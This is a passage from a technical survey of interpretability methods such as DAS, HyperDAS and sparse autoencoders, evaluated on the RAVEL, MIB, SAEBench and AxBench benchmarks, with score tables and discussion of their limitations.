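A low Iso score doesn't prove that a model stores two attributes together, because a better method might still separate them. Comparing methods gives some evidence. With DAS, swapping the continent feature changes the time zone 62% of the time, and RLAP, DBM and MDBM also entangle most attributes with the continent and time zone. Many time zones in the data begin with the name of a continent, as in "Europe/Moscow". MDAS largely removes this effect, so these attributes can be separated and the other methods failed to do so.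 All five methods leave country and language entangled. Because the methods have different training objectives, this makes it more likely that the cause is in Llama2-7B rather than in the methods.

How closely two attributes are related in the world doesn't fully explain whether they are entangled in the model. Knowing a city's language usually tells you its continent, yet the model represents the two separately enough that one can be changed without the other. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated but remain entangled. Perhaps the model represents both as parts of one location, or uses the same directions for both because the answers have the same format. Huang and colleagues' scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

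A different problem arises when one attribute entails another, as a city's country entails its continent. A perfect score for the country, like the MDAS loss, requires the model to place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. If the model derives the continent from the country, a feature that changes both would be faithful to the model but would get a lower Iso score. The error would then be in the hypothesis that the attributes are independent.

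If the model works this way, swapping the country should change the continent, but swapping the continent should not change the country. MDAS finds features for both at layer 16 with fairly small effects on each other, so Llama2-7B seems to store a continent at that layer that it doesn't recompute from the country. But MDAS optimizes for this result, so the same result from a method that doesn't would be stronger evidence.

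A different kind of measurement also suggests that some entanglement is in the model. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses overlap between the representations of facts to predict which other facts an edit will disturb. Many of the most entangled facts are about official languages, and the fact about Poland's official language is linked to 85 others.

MDAS changes the country of unseen cities 65.6% of the time, but this average doesn't show whether its feature works for about two thirds of cities and fails for the rest, or works unreliably for all of them. To distinguish these cases, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, link two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions. They then look for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

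Li and colleagues first tried this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a feature for the answer with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs on which it worked were mostly ones where "A and B" was false, which makes the answer equal to C. The feature therefore encoded C rather than the answer. They also apply the procedure to RAVEL, where a feature for the country might similarly work only for some kinds of city.

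### Letting the method choose the tokens

Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of each name and acknowledged that an attribute may be spread over several tokens. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, removed this restriction. Their method trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that generates settings for another procedure, here a DAS swap. For each pair of prompts it works as follows:

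1. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city", together with the language model's hidden vectors on both prompts.
2. It scores every pairing of a base token with a counterfactual token and selects the positions to swap.
3. It computes a vector *v* and reflects a shared set of learned directions with the matrix $I - 2vv^{\top}/(v^{\top}v)$. The reflection keeps the directions perpendicular and gives each attribute its own subspace.
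4. It swaps this subspace at the selected positions, and the language model completes the prompt.

Because of this flexibility, a hypernetwork with access to the question can learn to swap only when the question is about the target attribute. It would score perfectly on Iso without separating the attributes. Sun and colleagues observed this in training and prevented it by hiding the base prompt from the hypernetwork, starting where the prompt mentions the attribute. MDAS can't use this shortcut because its subspace and position are the same for every question.

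The table lists each method's Cause score, then its Iso score, on Llama3-8B. The symmetric version treats the base and counterfactual prompts the same way when choosing tokens.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
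| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

These scores aren't comparable with those for Llama2-7B. Sun and colleagues use a different model, list only the past tense and third-person singular for verbs, and leave out the gender bias of occupations. Their test prompts are new but most of the entities aren't, so the test is closer to the Context setting.

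HyperDAS raises both scores for cities by about 15 points, so some of the entanglement that remained with MDAS was due to MDAS itself. For verbs, HyperDAS separates the past tense from the singular almost perfectly, although MDAS failed to separate them in Llama2-7B. HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation for a single attribute.

It is less clear whether HyperDAS has located the attributes. Sun and colleagues argue that if a concept is stored in a particular place, reading it and changing it should involve the same place. But for three-token city names, the standard version usually takes the value from the last token of the counterfactual name and inserts it at the second-to-last token of the base name. The symmetric version, which uses the last token for both, does slightly better on cities, so the improvement there doesn't depend on the mismatch. On verbs it does much worse,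 so the standard version's near-perfect separation of the two verb forms is weaker evidence about the model.

Training can also produce an intervention that changes almost nothing. When Sun and colleagues trained one symmetric hypernetwork for all five entity types, it scored 2.0 on Cause and 98.8 on Iso for laureates, so its average Disentangle score of 54.8 overstates how well it works. When they let the standard version swap whole hidden vectors at the chosen tokens instead of a subspace, it scored 0.8 and 97.4 on cities. Because a full swap changes every attribute, the hypernetwork had learned to make almost no difference.

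Latitude and longitude remain hard to change separately, even when the method can choose tokens freely. The vectors *v* that HyperDAS computes form separate clusters for most city attributes, but those for latitude and longitude are highly similar, so the method swaps nearly the same subspace for both.

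## A shared benchmark across tasks and models

RAVEL tests facts that a model stored during training, such as the country of a city. Other variables arise only while the model processes a prompt, such as which option in a quiz question is correct, or whether an addition carries a one. MIB, the benchmark that supplied the small causal model for cities, covers both kinds and compares the same methods across several language models. Its circuit track tests methods for finding the components and connections that a model needs for a task, while its causal variable track tests methods for finding the part of a hidden vector that plays the role of a given variable.

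### Five tasks and four models

The causal variable track uses these tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- Arithmetic: add two numbers of up to two digits.
- MCQA: answer a multiple-choice question about an object's color, which the prompt has already stated.
- ARC: answer a multiple-choice science question at grade-school level.
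- RAVEL: give the continent, country or language of a city.

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because other researchers had studied them extensively. They added MCQA and ARC because these tasks were less studied. MCQA and ARC have the same format and the same two variables, but only ARC requires knowledge from outside the prompt.

The models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small (117M parameters). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the benchmark concentrates on pairs of task and model where the model is right at least 75% of the time, because a model that usually fails at a task may have no working algorithm to locate. The city prompts are an exception, since neither Llama nor Gemma reaches 75% on them.

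*PLOT-DAS*, a submission to the benchmark from 2026, puts the number of combinations of task, model and variable at 26. They break down as follows:

| Task | Variables | Models | Training examples | Public / private test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Output position, output token | All four | 10,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Addition | Carry | Gemma, Llama | 34,400 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| MCQA | Answer position, answer token | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 | 50 / 50 |
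| ARC, easy questions | Answer position, answer token | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 | 1,188 / 1,188 |
| RAVEL | Continent, country, language | Gemma, Llama | 100,000 | 1,000 (only one figure given) |

Every example comes with a fixed counterfactual, so all methods are tested on the same swaps. Researchers can download everything except the private test set. To get a score on that set, they must upload their trained featurizer, which makes it harder to tune a method to it. The private IOI prompts also use names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test prompts.

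### How counterfactuals separate two variables

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model might first find the correct option's position and then look up its letter. The causal model has one variable for each step, the answer position and the answer token. The choice of counterfactual determines whether a swap can distinguish the two variables.

Suppose the base question is "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with the options A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown. The model should answer "D". The table shows what each variable predicts after a swap with three kinds of counterfactual question.

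| Counterfactual question | Its own answer | Output if the position is swapped | Output if the token is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letters, correct option second | B | B | B |
| Letters P to S, correct option fourth | S | D | S |
| Letters P to S, correct option second | Q | B | Q |

The first kind doesn't distinguish the variables. The second does, but swapping the position variable should give "D", which is also the answer if the swap does nothing. Only the third kind has a different expected output for each possibility: "B" for the position, "Q" for the token and "D" for no effect.

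If the three kinds count equally, we can work out what some idealized swaps would score:

| What the swap does | Score for answer position | Score for answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 0% |
| Transfers only the position | 100% | 33% |
| Transfers only the letter | 33% | 100% |

For the answer position, the full-vector baseline averages 44% across layers in Gemma, 46% in Llama and 49% in Qwen, not far above the score for a swap that does nothing or transfers the finished letter. But in Qwen's best layer it scores 99%. At that depth, swapping the whole vector must transfer the position while leaving the base question to supply the letter. This fits the hypothesis that the model computes the position first and the letter later. It also means there is nothing to disentangle at that layer, because swapping the whole vector already works.

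The answer token can be easy to change for a different reason. The benchmark allows swaps at the letter of the correct option in the question, among other places. Replacing an early layer's vector at "D" with the one from "Q" should have much the same effect as relabelling the option in the prompt, and the model will probably answer "Q". This swap changes the question, so it can work without locating any variable that the model computed. That may be why the full vector averages as much as 61% for the answer token in Gemma and 77% in Llama.

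The addition task follows the same principle. Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47. In the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the model should write 2 and carry 1 to get 42. In the counterfactual, 0 + 7 = 7, so there is no carry. If a swap replaces only the carry, the tens become 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the last digit stays 2, so the output should be 32. A swap that also transfers the last digit gives 37, one that transfers the whole sum gives 77, and one that does nothing gives 42. Since 32 is not the answer to either sum, a model that outputs it has probably combined the base's digits with the counterfactual's carry.

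### What a submission contains

For each variable, a submission contains a trained featurizer, its inverse and the indices of the coordinates that make up the feature. Researchers can supply these for all or only some layers, along with a script that finds the right token in each prompt. If their featurizer isn't one of the built-in types, they also upload code for it. The official sample, mib-bench's *mib-causalvariable-example*, contains these files for one variable, the answer position in Gemma, and takes up 86 MB.

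The format doesn't restrict how researchers train the featurizer, so they can directly compare a rotation trained on thousands of interventions with a dictionary trained without labels, although the two methods use very different amounts of information about the variable.

For the baselines, Mueller and colleagues reduced this difference by giving neurons, principal components and SAE latents the same kind of DBM mask. But the masks are not equally easy to learn. Inactive latents make the SAE mask harder to learn, as described earlier, and a mask over principal components can be hard to learn from few examples. In principle, a mask over neurons or a full set of components can always at least match the full-vector baseline, because opening every gate swaps the entire vector. Yet for the answer token in Qwen, the mask over components averages 22% and the full vector 35%. The mask must have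 learned a poor selection from the training data, so its low score doesn't show that the components themselves are useless.

### The baseline scores

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy as a percentage, averaged over all layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* explains that each layer's score comes from its highest-scoring token position. The scores are also averaged over the different kinds of counterfactual.

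| Variable and model | DAS | DBM, neurons | DBM, components | DBM, SAE latents | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Language, Gemma | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
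| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Answer position, Gemma | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Answer token, Gemma | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
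| Answer token, Llama | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer token, Qwen | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| Carry, Gemma | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

In their abstract, Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best and that SAE features are no better than neurons. The layer averages support the claim about DAS, which has the highest average in 13 of these 14 rows, all except the carry in Gemma.

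DAS leads less consistently at the best layer, where masks match or beat it in four rows: the answer token in Gemma and Llama, the answer position in Qwen, and the carry in Gemma. Across all 14 rows, DAS leads the mask over neurons by an average of 10 points when scores are averaged over layers, but by only 5 points at the best layer.

SAEs do worse than neurons in all 12 layer averages that include them, which also agrees with the abstract. On their project page, Mueller and colleagues mention one exception, the continent in Gemma. The SAE leads there by 72 to 71 at the best layer, and it also leads by one point for the language and the carry in Gemma. These differences are too small to mean much.

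SAEs still have a higher layer average than principal components in 10 of the 12 rows, tie in one, and trail by one point in the other. Their average also matches or exceeds that of the full-vector baseline in every row. Mueller and colleagues call SAEs high-variance because they sometimes perform close to the best methods and sometimes close to the worst.

For the city attributes, a swap that does nothing scores about 50%, so even DAS scores low on the country, averaging 57% in Gemma and 58% in Llama. The mask over neurons averages 53%. Principal components and SAEs average 47% to 50%, which is no evidence that they have isolated the country.

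### Averages over layers and best layers

A method's score at its best layer shows whether it can isolate the variable anywhere in the model, while its average over all layers also includes layers where the variable may not exist yet or where the model no longer uses it.

A method can therefore isolate a variable perfectly wherever it exists and still have a low average. Suppose the answer position exists as a separate variable in only 6 of Gemma-2 2B's 26 layers, and a method isolates it perfectly in those 6. If the method scores 33% in each of the other 20, which is the score for doing nothing, its average is 49%. Another method that scores 60% in every layer has a higher average but never isolates the variable.

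Something similar may happen with the answer position in Qwen, where all four methods with a score reach 99% or 100% at their best layer but their averages range from 49% to 78%. The four are equally good for finding one place where the position can be changed, but DAS is clearly ahead for following the variable through the network. However, a high average could partly reflect a method's flexibility, since a flexible method can produce an effect in a layer where the model has no such variable, as DAS did in an untrained model in CausalGym.

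The best-layer score is also easy to inflate. For the answer token, even the full-vector baseline gets 99% or 100%, because a full swap at the last token of the last layer always succeeds. Without this variable, DAS has the highest best-layer score in 9 of the 11 remaining rows, ties with principal components for the answer position in Qwen, and loses only on the carry in Gemma. Much of the masks' apparent success at the best layer therefore comes from the answer token.

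Taking the maximum over many layers also favours lucky results. With 26 layers, one may score a few points above its true accuracy by chance, particularly when the test set is small.

### The carry that methods fail to find

In Gemma, no method does much better at locating the carry in addition than swapping the entire vector. The averages range from 29% for the full vector to 33% for the mask over neurons. The carry seems an obvious variable to look for because people use one when they add on paper.

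The chance level is hard to say exactly because it depends on how the additions are paired. In random pairs, the two sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time, and not intervening then gives the right answer, whereas it never does if we choose only pairs with different carries. The full-vector baseline is therefore a safer comparison. In Gemma, DAS improves on that baseline by only 2 points on average and shows no gain at the best layer.

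The result is different in Llama, where DAS averages 54% and reaches 65% at its best layer, about 20 points above the full vector on both measures. DAS has probably found part of what determines the carry, but its score is still well below the 91% it reaches for the answer position in the same model.

One possible explanation is that Gemma doesn't compute a carry as a separate quantity. It might estimate the size of the sum and work out its last digit separately, then combine them. The carry could also be spread over several tokens or be somewhere the benchmark doesn't search. A third possibility is that the methods need better settings. There is some support for this in Gemma, where the masks beat DAS by 8 or 9 points at the best layer even though DAS could in principle have matched a mask over neurons or components.

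Better training alone may not be enough in Llama. In the 2025 shared task, one team submitted two versions of DAS with non-linear functions added, and both raised the layer averages for Llama's city attributes by 8 to 12 points. The team entered one of them for the carry in Llama, where it scored 53% on average and 65% at the best layer, almost the same as ordinary DAS.

### Few examples and preset sizes

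MCQA has only 110 training examples, each with three kinds of counterfactual, which gives 330 pairs before removing those that the model gets wrong. Even with so little data, DAS has the highest layer average for both variables in all three models, though it has far more values to fit than a mask over neurons. The test questions closely resemble the training questions, which all ask about the colors of objects, so even a method that learned something specific to this format could do well.

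The small test set makes individual scores imprecise. For the answer position in Gemma, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that one pair is worth 0.8 points, so there are about 125 pairs. If we treat them as independent, the standard error is about 2 points for a score of 93% and nearly 4 for a score of 77%. The 9-point gap between DAS and the mask over neurons at the best layer is probably real, but a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

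Across three training runs of the paper's own method at one layer and token, scores varied by ±0.9 points, which doesn't include the uncertainty from having few test questions. The paper reports its other scores from a single run, as Mueller and colleagues do.

The baselines might also do better with more tuning. Mueller and colleagues fixed the number of DAS dimensions in advance, so a different number could raise the DAS scores, and other training settings could raise the mask scores. The table compares the methods under one reasonable set of choices, and its scores aren't upper limits for any of them.

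### Searching fewer places

DAS is expensive to run on the whole benchmark because it needs a new rotation for every layer and token position. PLOT-DAS gives the number as 72 sites for each combination of task, model and variable. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, try to identify the promising sites first:

1. For each variable in the causal model, record how swapping it should change the output over a set of prompt pairs. In the third multiple-choice example above, swapping the position should make "B" more likely and "D" less likely.
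2. For each site in the language model, swap the activations there and record how the output probabilities change.
3. Match variables to the sites whose swaps have the most similar effects.
4. Change the activations at the best sites directly, or train DAS only there.

The matching step uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. Let $u_i$ be the list of effects for variable *i* and $v_j$ the list for site *j*. Leaving out a term that smooths the solution, the method finds the matrix *T* that solves

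$$\min_{T \geq 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \lVert u_i - v_j \rVert^2, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n},$$

where *m* is the number of variables and *n* the number of sites. A large $T_{ij}$ means that site *j* is a good match for variable *i*. The last condition forces every site to match something, even if it is irrelevant, so Chang and colleagues relax it when there are many candidates.

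On MCQA in Gemma, training DAS only at the selected sites was about 20 times faster than training it everywhere, and nearly as accurate. A version that swaps principal components without gradient descent came within 3.5 points of full DAS. The mask over components in the baseline table fell much further behind, which suggests that the mask partly explains the low scores of principal components there. The comparison isn't exact, because PLOT also adjusts the strength of the intervention and can combine several sites.

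PLOT-DAS applies this approach to 12 of the 26 combinations and trains rotations at two to six sites for each. Its scores on the public test sets are self-reported. The table compares eight of these scores with the best-layer scores of the original DAS baseline.

| Variable and model | PLOT-DAS | DAS baseline, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 85.6 | 85 |
| Country, Gemma | 61.5 | 67 |
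| Language, Gemma | 62.9 | 70 |
| Answer position, Gemma | 95.5 | 93 |
| Answer position, Qwen | 100 | 100 |
| Answer token, Gemma | 90.8 | 97 |
| Answer token, Qwen | 84.9 | 95 |
| Carry, Gemma | 44.8 | 35 |

PLOT-DAS does about as well as the baseline for the continent and the answer position, and worse for the country, the language and the answer token. Its documentation suggests that site selection struggles when a variable has many possible values, as the country and language do. The carry score is higher than that of DAS but about the same as the best-layer scores of the masks, so this variable remains unsolved in Gemma. (The submission used quick trial settings for it.)

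Scores from new methods are not always comparable with these. For example, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports results for a mixture of factor analyzers on the validation split. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* makes a fair comparison with the DAS baseline by using the same number of dimensions at each site.

PLOT-DAS also includes IOI in GPT-2, where the swaps take place in attention heads. The causal model has linear parameters, and the score is a mean squared error, so lower is better and the results can't be averaged with the accuracies above. With three heads for each variable, PLOT-DAS has an error of 5.16 for the output token and 16.0 for the output position, or typical errors of about 2.3 and 4.0 after taking square roots. According to its documentation, the weaker results on IOI are partly due to the way the method records the effects of swaps.

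The submission's highest score on ARC illustrates the problem with best-layer rankings. PLOT-DAS reports 99.9% for the answer token in Gemma, but the rotations it trained for this variable score only between 4% and 79%. The 99.9% comes from the last token of the last layer, where PLOT-DAS trained nothing. When a submission covers a layer but has no featurizer for one of its token positions, the benchmark's software uses an identity featurizer there, which swaps the whole vector. The score therefore comes from swapping the full vector that holds the model's finished answer. The rules allow this, and the submission's documentation explains it.

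## How sparse autoencoders score in direct comparisons

SAEs score lower than DAS on both RAVEL and MIB, and on MIB they also score lower than masks over plain neurons. Other researchers have tested SAEs on different models and for different purposes, and the earliest of these comparisons favoured SAEs.

### Fewer patches than principal components

Cunningham and colleagues found that they could shift a model's predictions by a given amount by swapping fewer SAE latents than principal components. They tested this on indirect object identification in layer 11 of Pythia-410M, using counterfactual prompts that changed the indirect object, for example from "Bob" to "Vanessa". They swapped latents at every token and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those for the counterfactual prompt, which is zero when the two are identical.

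Part of this advantage comes from sparsity, since latents that are zero on both prompts never need to be swapped. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much the swaps changed the hidden vectors, and the SAE achieved the same effect with a smaller change. A dictionary they trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

The SAE does worse than principal components when the aim is to transfer everything. Swapping all the principal components replaces the entire vector, so the divergence must fall to zero. But swapping all the latents leaves the base prompt's reconstruction error in place, so the divergence levels off above zero. It levels off at a higher value for sparser dictionaries, which reconstruct less accurately.

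The experiment didn't include DAS or a mask over neurons, and it didn't test whether other information stayed the same. It shows that SAEs can describe the cause of one behaviour more compactly than PCA, but it doesn't show that they isolate a variable.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, added the missing comparisons. They used RAVEL's city prompts to test whether public SAEs have one set of latents for a city's country and another for its continent. GPT-2 small answers accurately about few cities, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept 40 cities whose names are single tokens. These cities give 1,600 ordered pairs for each attribute, including each city paired with itself, and they used 20% for testing.

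They compared four SAEs:

- OpenAI's uses the top-k rule.
- Joseph Bloom's is a standard ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.
- Apollo Research's first SAE also learns to preserve the model's output when its reconstruction replaces the hidden vector.
- Apollo Research's second SAE learns, in addition, to preserve the hidden vectors in later layers.

Chaudhary and Geiger trained a DBM mask to choose the coordinates for neurons and for latents. For DAS, they learned the rotation and the mask together, so they did not have to fix the number of dimensions in advance. The table gives the Cause and Iso scores for layer 1, in that order, and the Disentangle scores for country and continent in layers 1 and 5.

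| Coordinates | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Disentangle, layer 1 | Disentangle, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 / 46 | 48 / 97 | 71, 72 | 73, 72 |
| DAS | 94 / 93 | 94 / 99 | 94, 96 | 94, 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 / 51 | 49 / 97 | 73, 73 | 70, 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 / 36 | 37 / 52 | 43, 45 | 64, 62 |
| Apollo SAE, first | 84 / 24 | 24 / 81 | 54, 52 | 44, 40 |
| Apollo SAE, second | 86 / 33 | 32 / 82 | 59, 57 | 44, 39 |

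Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the OpenAI SAE matches neurons, the others do worse, and none comes close to DAS.

The neurons' score of about 72 may reflect no separation between country and continent. Suppose 47% of the pairs share a continent, which is plausible for 40 well-known cities. Swapping the whole vector would then always change the country and would give the right continent in 47% of cases. Making no swap would always keep the country and would give the right continent equally often. Both would score about 73. The learned neuron masks seem to do roughly this, since the country mask swaps 89% of the neurons and the continent mask only 12%. The OpenAI SAE has nearly the same pattern of scores, so it may not separate the two attributes either.

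The other SAEs probably score lower because their reconstructions damage the hidden vector. When the Bloom SAE's reconstruction replaces the vector in layer 1, GPT-2 gets the country right for only 56% of the cities, compared with 95% for the OpenAI SAE. However, the figure for Apollo's second SAE is 1%, which is hard to reconcile with its Cause score of 86 for the country.

DAS scores around 95 through the first seven layers, so there are linear subspaces that separate country from continent for these cities. A dictionary whose latents spanned those subspaces could score equally well. However, the test pairs are new combinations of the same 40 cities, so the result doesn't show that the subspaces would work for a city outside the training data.

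### What SAEBench measures

Apollo's two SAEs and OpenAI's are attempts to improve on the standard design, and there have been many others. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, compares seven such designs. They trained more than 200 SAEs on identical data from one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They scored each SAE on eight measures, including how well it reconstructs the model's activations, how well a language model can describe its latents, and how cleanly it separates concepts.

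One of the eight is a version of RAVEL with three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates, in which a DBM mask selects the latents. As an upper reference, Karvonen and colleagues trained a rotation and a mask together on the same task and got a Disentangle score of 0.87. They leave out the SAE's reconstruction error during the swap because adding it back lowered the Cause score and often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. We would expect this if the error still contains some information about the base entity's attributes.

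Two further measures, both new, set latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is a stricter test than steering, because removing a concept requires finding every latent that carries it, while changing only a few of them may be enough to alter the output.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with texts that each belong to one of several classes, such as biographies of attorneys, dentists and accountants. It proceeds as follows:

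1. Train a linear probe to recognize each class *j*, and record its accuracy $A_j$.
2. For each class *i*, use a probe to select the latents that contribute most to recognizing it.
3. Set those latents to zero, and measure the new accuracy $A_{i,j}$ of every probe.

With the sign arranged so that higher is better, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

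If removing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 25 points and each other probe's accuracy by 2 points, and the same holds for every profession, the score is 0.23.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The test removes the latents that a probe associates with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions when the sexes are balanced:

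$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 78% and 96%, the score is 0.5, so the removal closed half the gap.

TPP and SCR are quick to compute because they don't run the language model after changing the latents. For the same reason, they can't show whether the model uses those latents.

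### Better reconstruction does not ensure better separation

When fewer than 100 latents are active at a time, the designs differ clearly in reconstruction quality, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. But Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a hierarchy of broad and narrow concepts, come first on five of the eight measures, including RAVEL, TPP and SCR, when 40 to 200 latents are active. Hierarchical designs lead by 30% to 40% on SCR and on feature absorption, another of the measures.

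Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another. Every city in India is in Asia, so a dictionary with a latent for India needs one fewer active latent if its latent for Asia does not activate on Indian cities. The Asia latent then means "in Asia, except India" and is no longer a good label for the continent.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and have latents that are easier to describe, but absorption gets worse, and so does SCR for most designs. The exception is Matryoshka SAEs, whose SCR scores generally improve with size. RAVEL and TPP scores tend to be highest with more than 400 active latents, well above the usual 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tighter limit on active latents forces several concepts into one latent.

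The SAE results on the two shared benchmarks may partly reflect which designs were available. The ReLU design that Huang and colleagues used does worse than every other design on the RAVEL measure in *SAEBench*, and Mueller and colleagues tested no Matryoshka SAEs. However, the advantage of hierarchical designs on SCR doesn't appear in Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods still beat SAEs on several of their tasks.

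### Detecting and steering concepts

Researchers also want to use SAEs for concept detection (recognizing whether a text expresses a concept) and steering (pushing the model to write about a concept). Both tasks resemble localization, but neither requires a causal model or a counterfactual prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora, et al., 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

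The 500 concepts for each layer come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written descriptions of SAE latents. Each concept therefore describes a latent in Gemma Scope, which ought to help the SAE. A language model wrote 144 training texts per concept, half of which express the concept. The detection test adds hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense.

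To steer, most methods add a multiple of one direction to the hidden vectors while the model answers an ordinary instruction. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Averages over the four layers are as follows:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
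|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA, first component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
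| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

For detecting a concept, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent whose description matches the concept does little better than the first principal component. Choosing the latent whose activations best separate the training texts closes most of the gap to the supervised methods, but the SAE then only matches a classifier that uses word counts from the text and no information from inside the model.

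Choosing the latent this way doesn't help with steering. The linear probe is among the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering and takes the model's output into account during training. It is by far the best of the methods that use a single direction. The supervised steering vector is also trained on the model's output but comes last, so this kind of training isn't enough by itself.

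Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's poor result to the descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns. Steering also tests something different from an interchange intervention. A direction that makes the model mention Europe in every answer would score well on *AxBench*, even if swapping it could not change the continent the model assigns to Paris.

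### Probes built from latents

An SAE might still be useful for detection when training data is poor. If its latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope. The tasks include recognizing front-page headlines and telling whether a social media post is happy.

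Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE probes from the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differ most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers that work directly on the hidden vector, including logistic regression and a small neural network. Because a method could win by luck when many SAE probes are compared with many alternatives, they tested what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from the standard classifiers alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the test scores of the two picks.

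With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won the validation round in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder:

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | One class makes up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | Below logistic regression on average |
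| Different test data | Eight tasks with, for example, the language changed | Often below logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in settings where labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, because validation scores predict test scores poorly in those settings.

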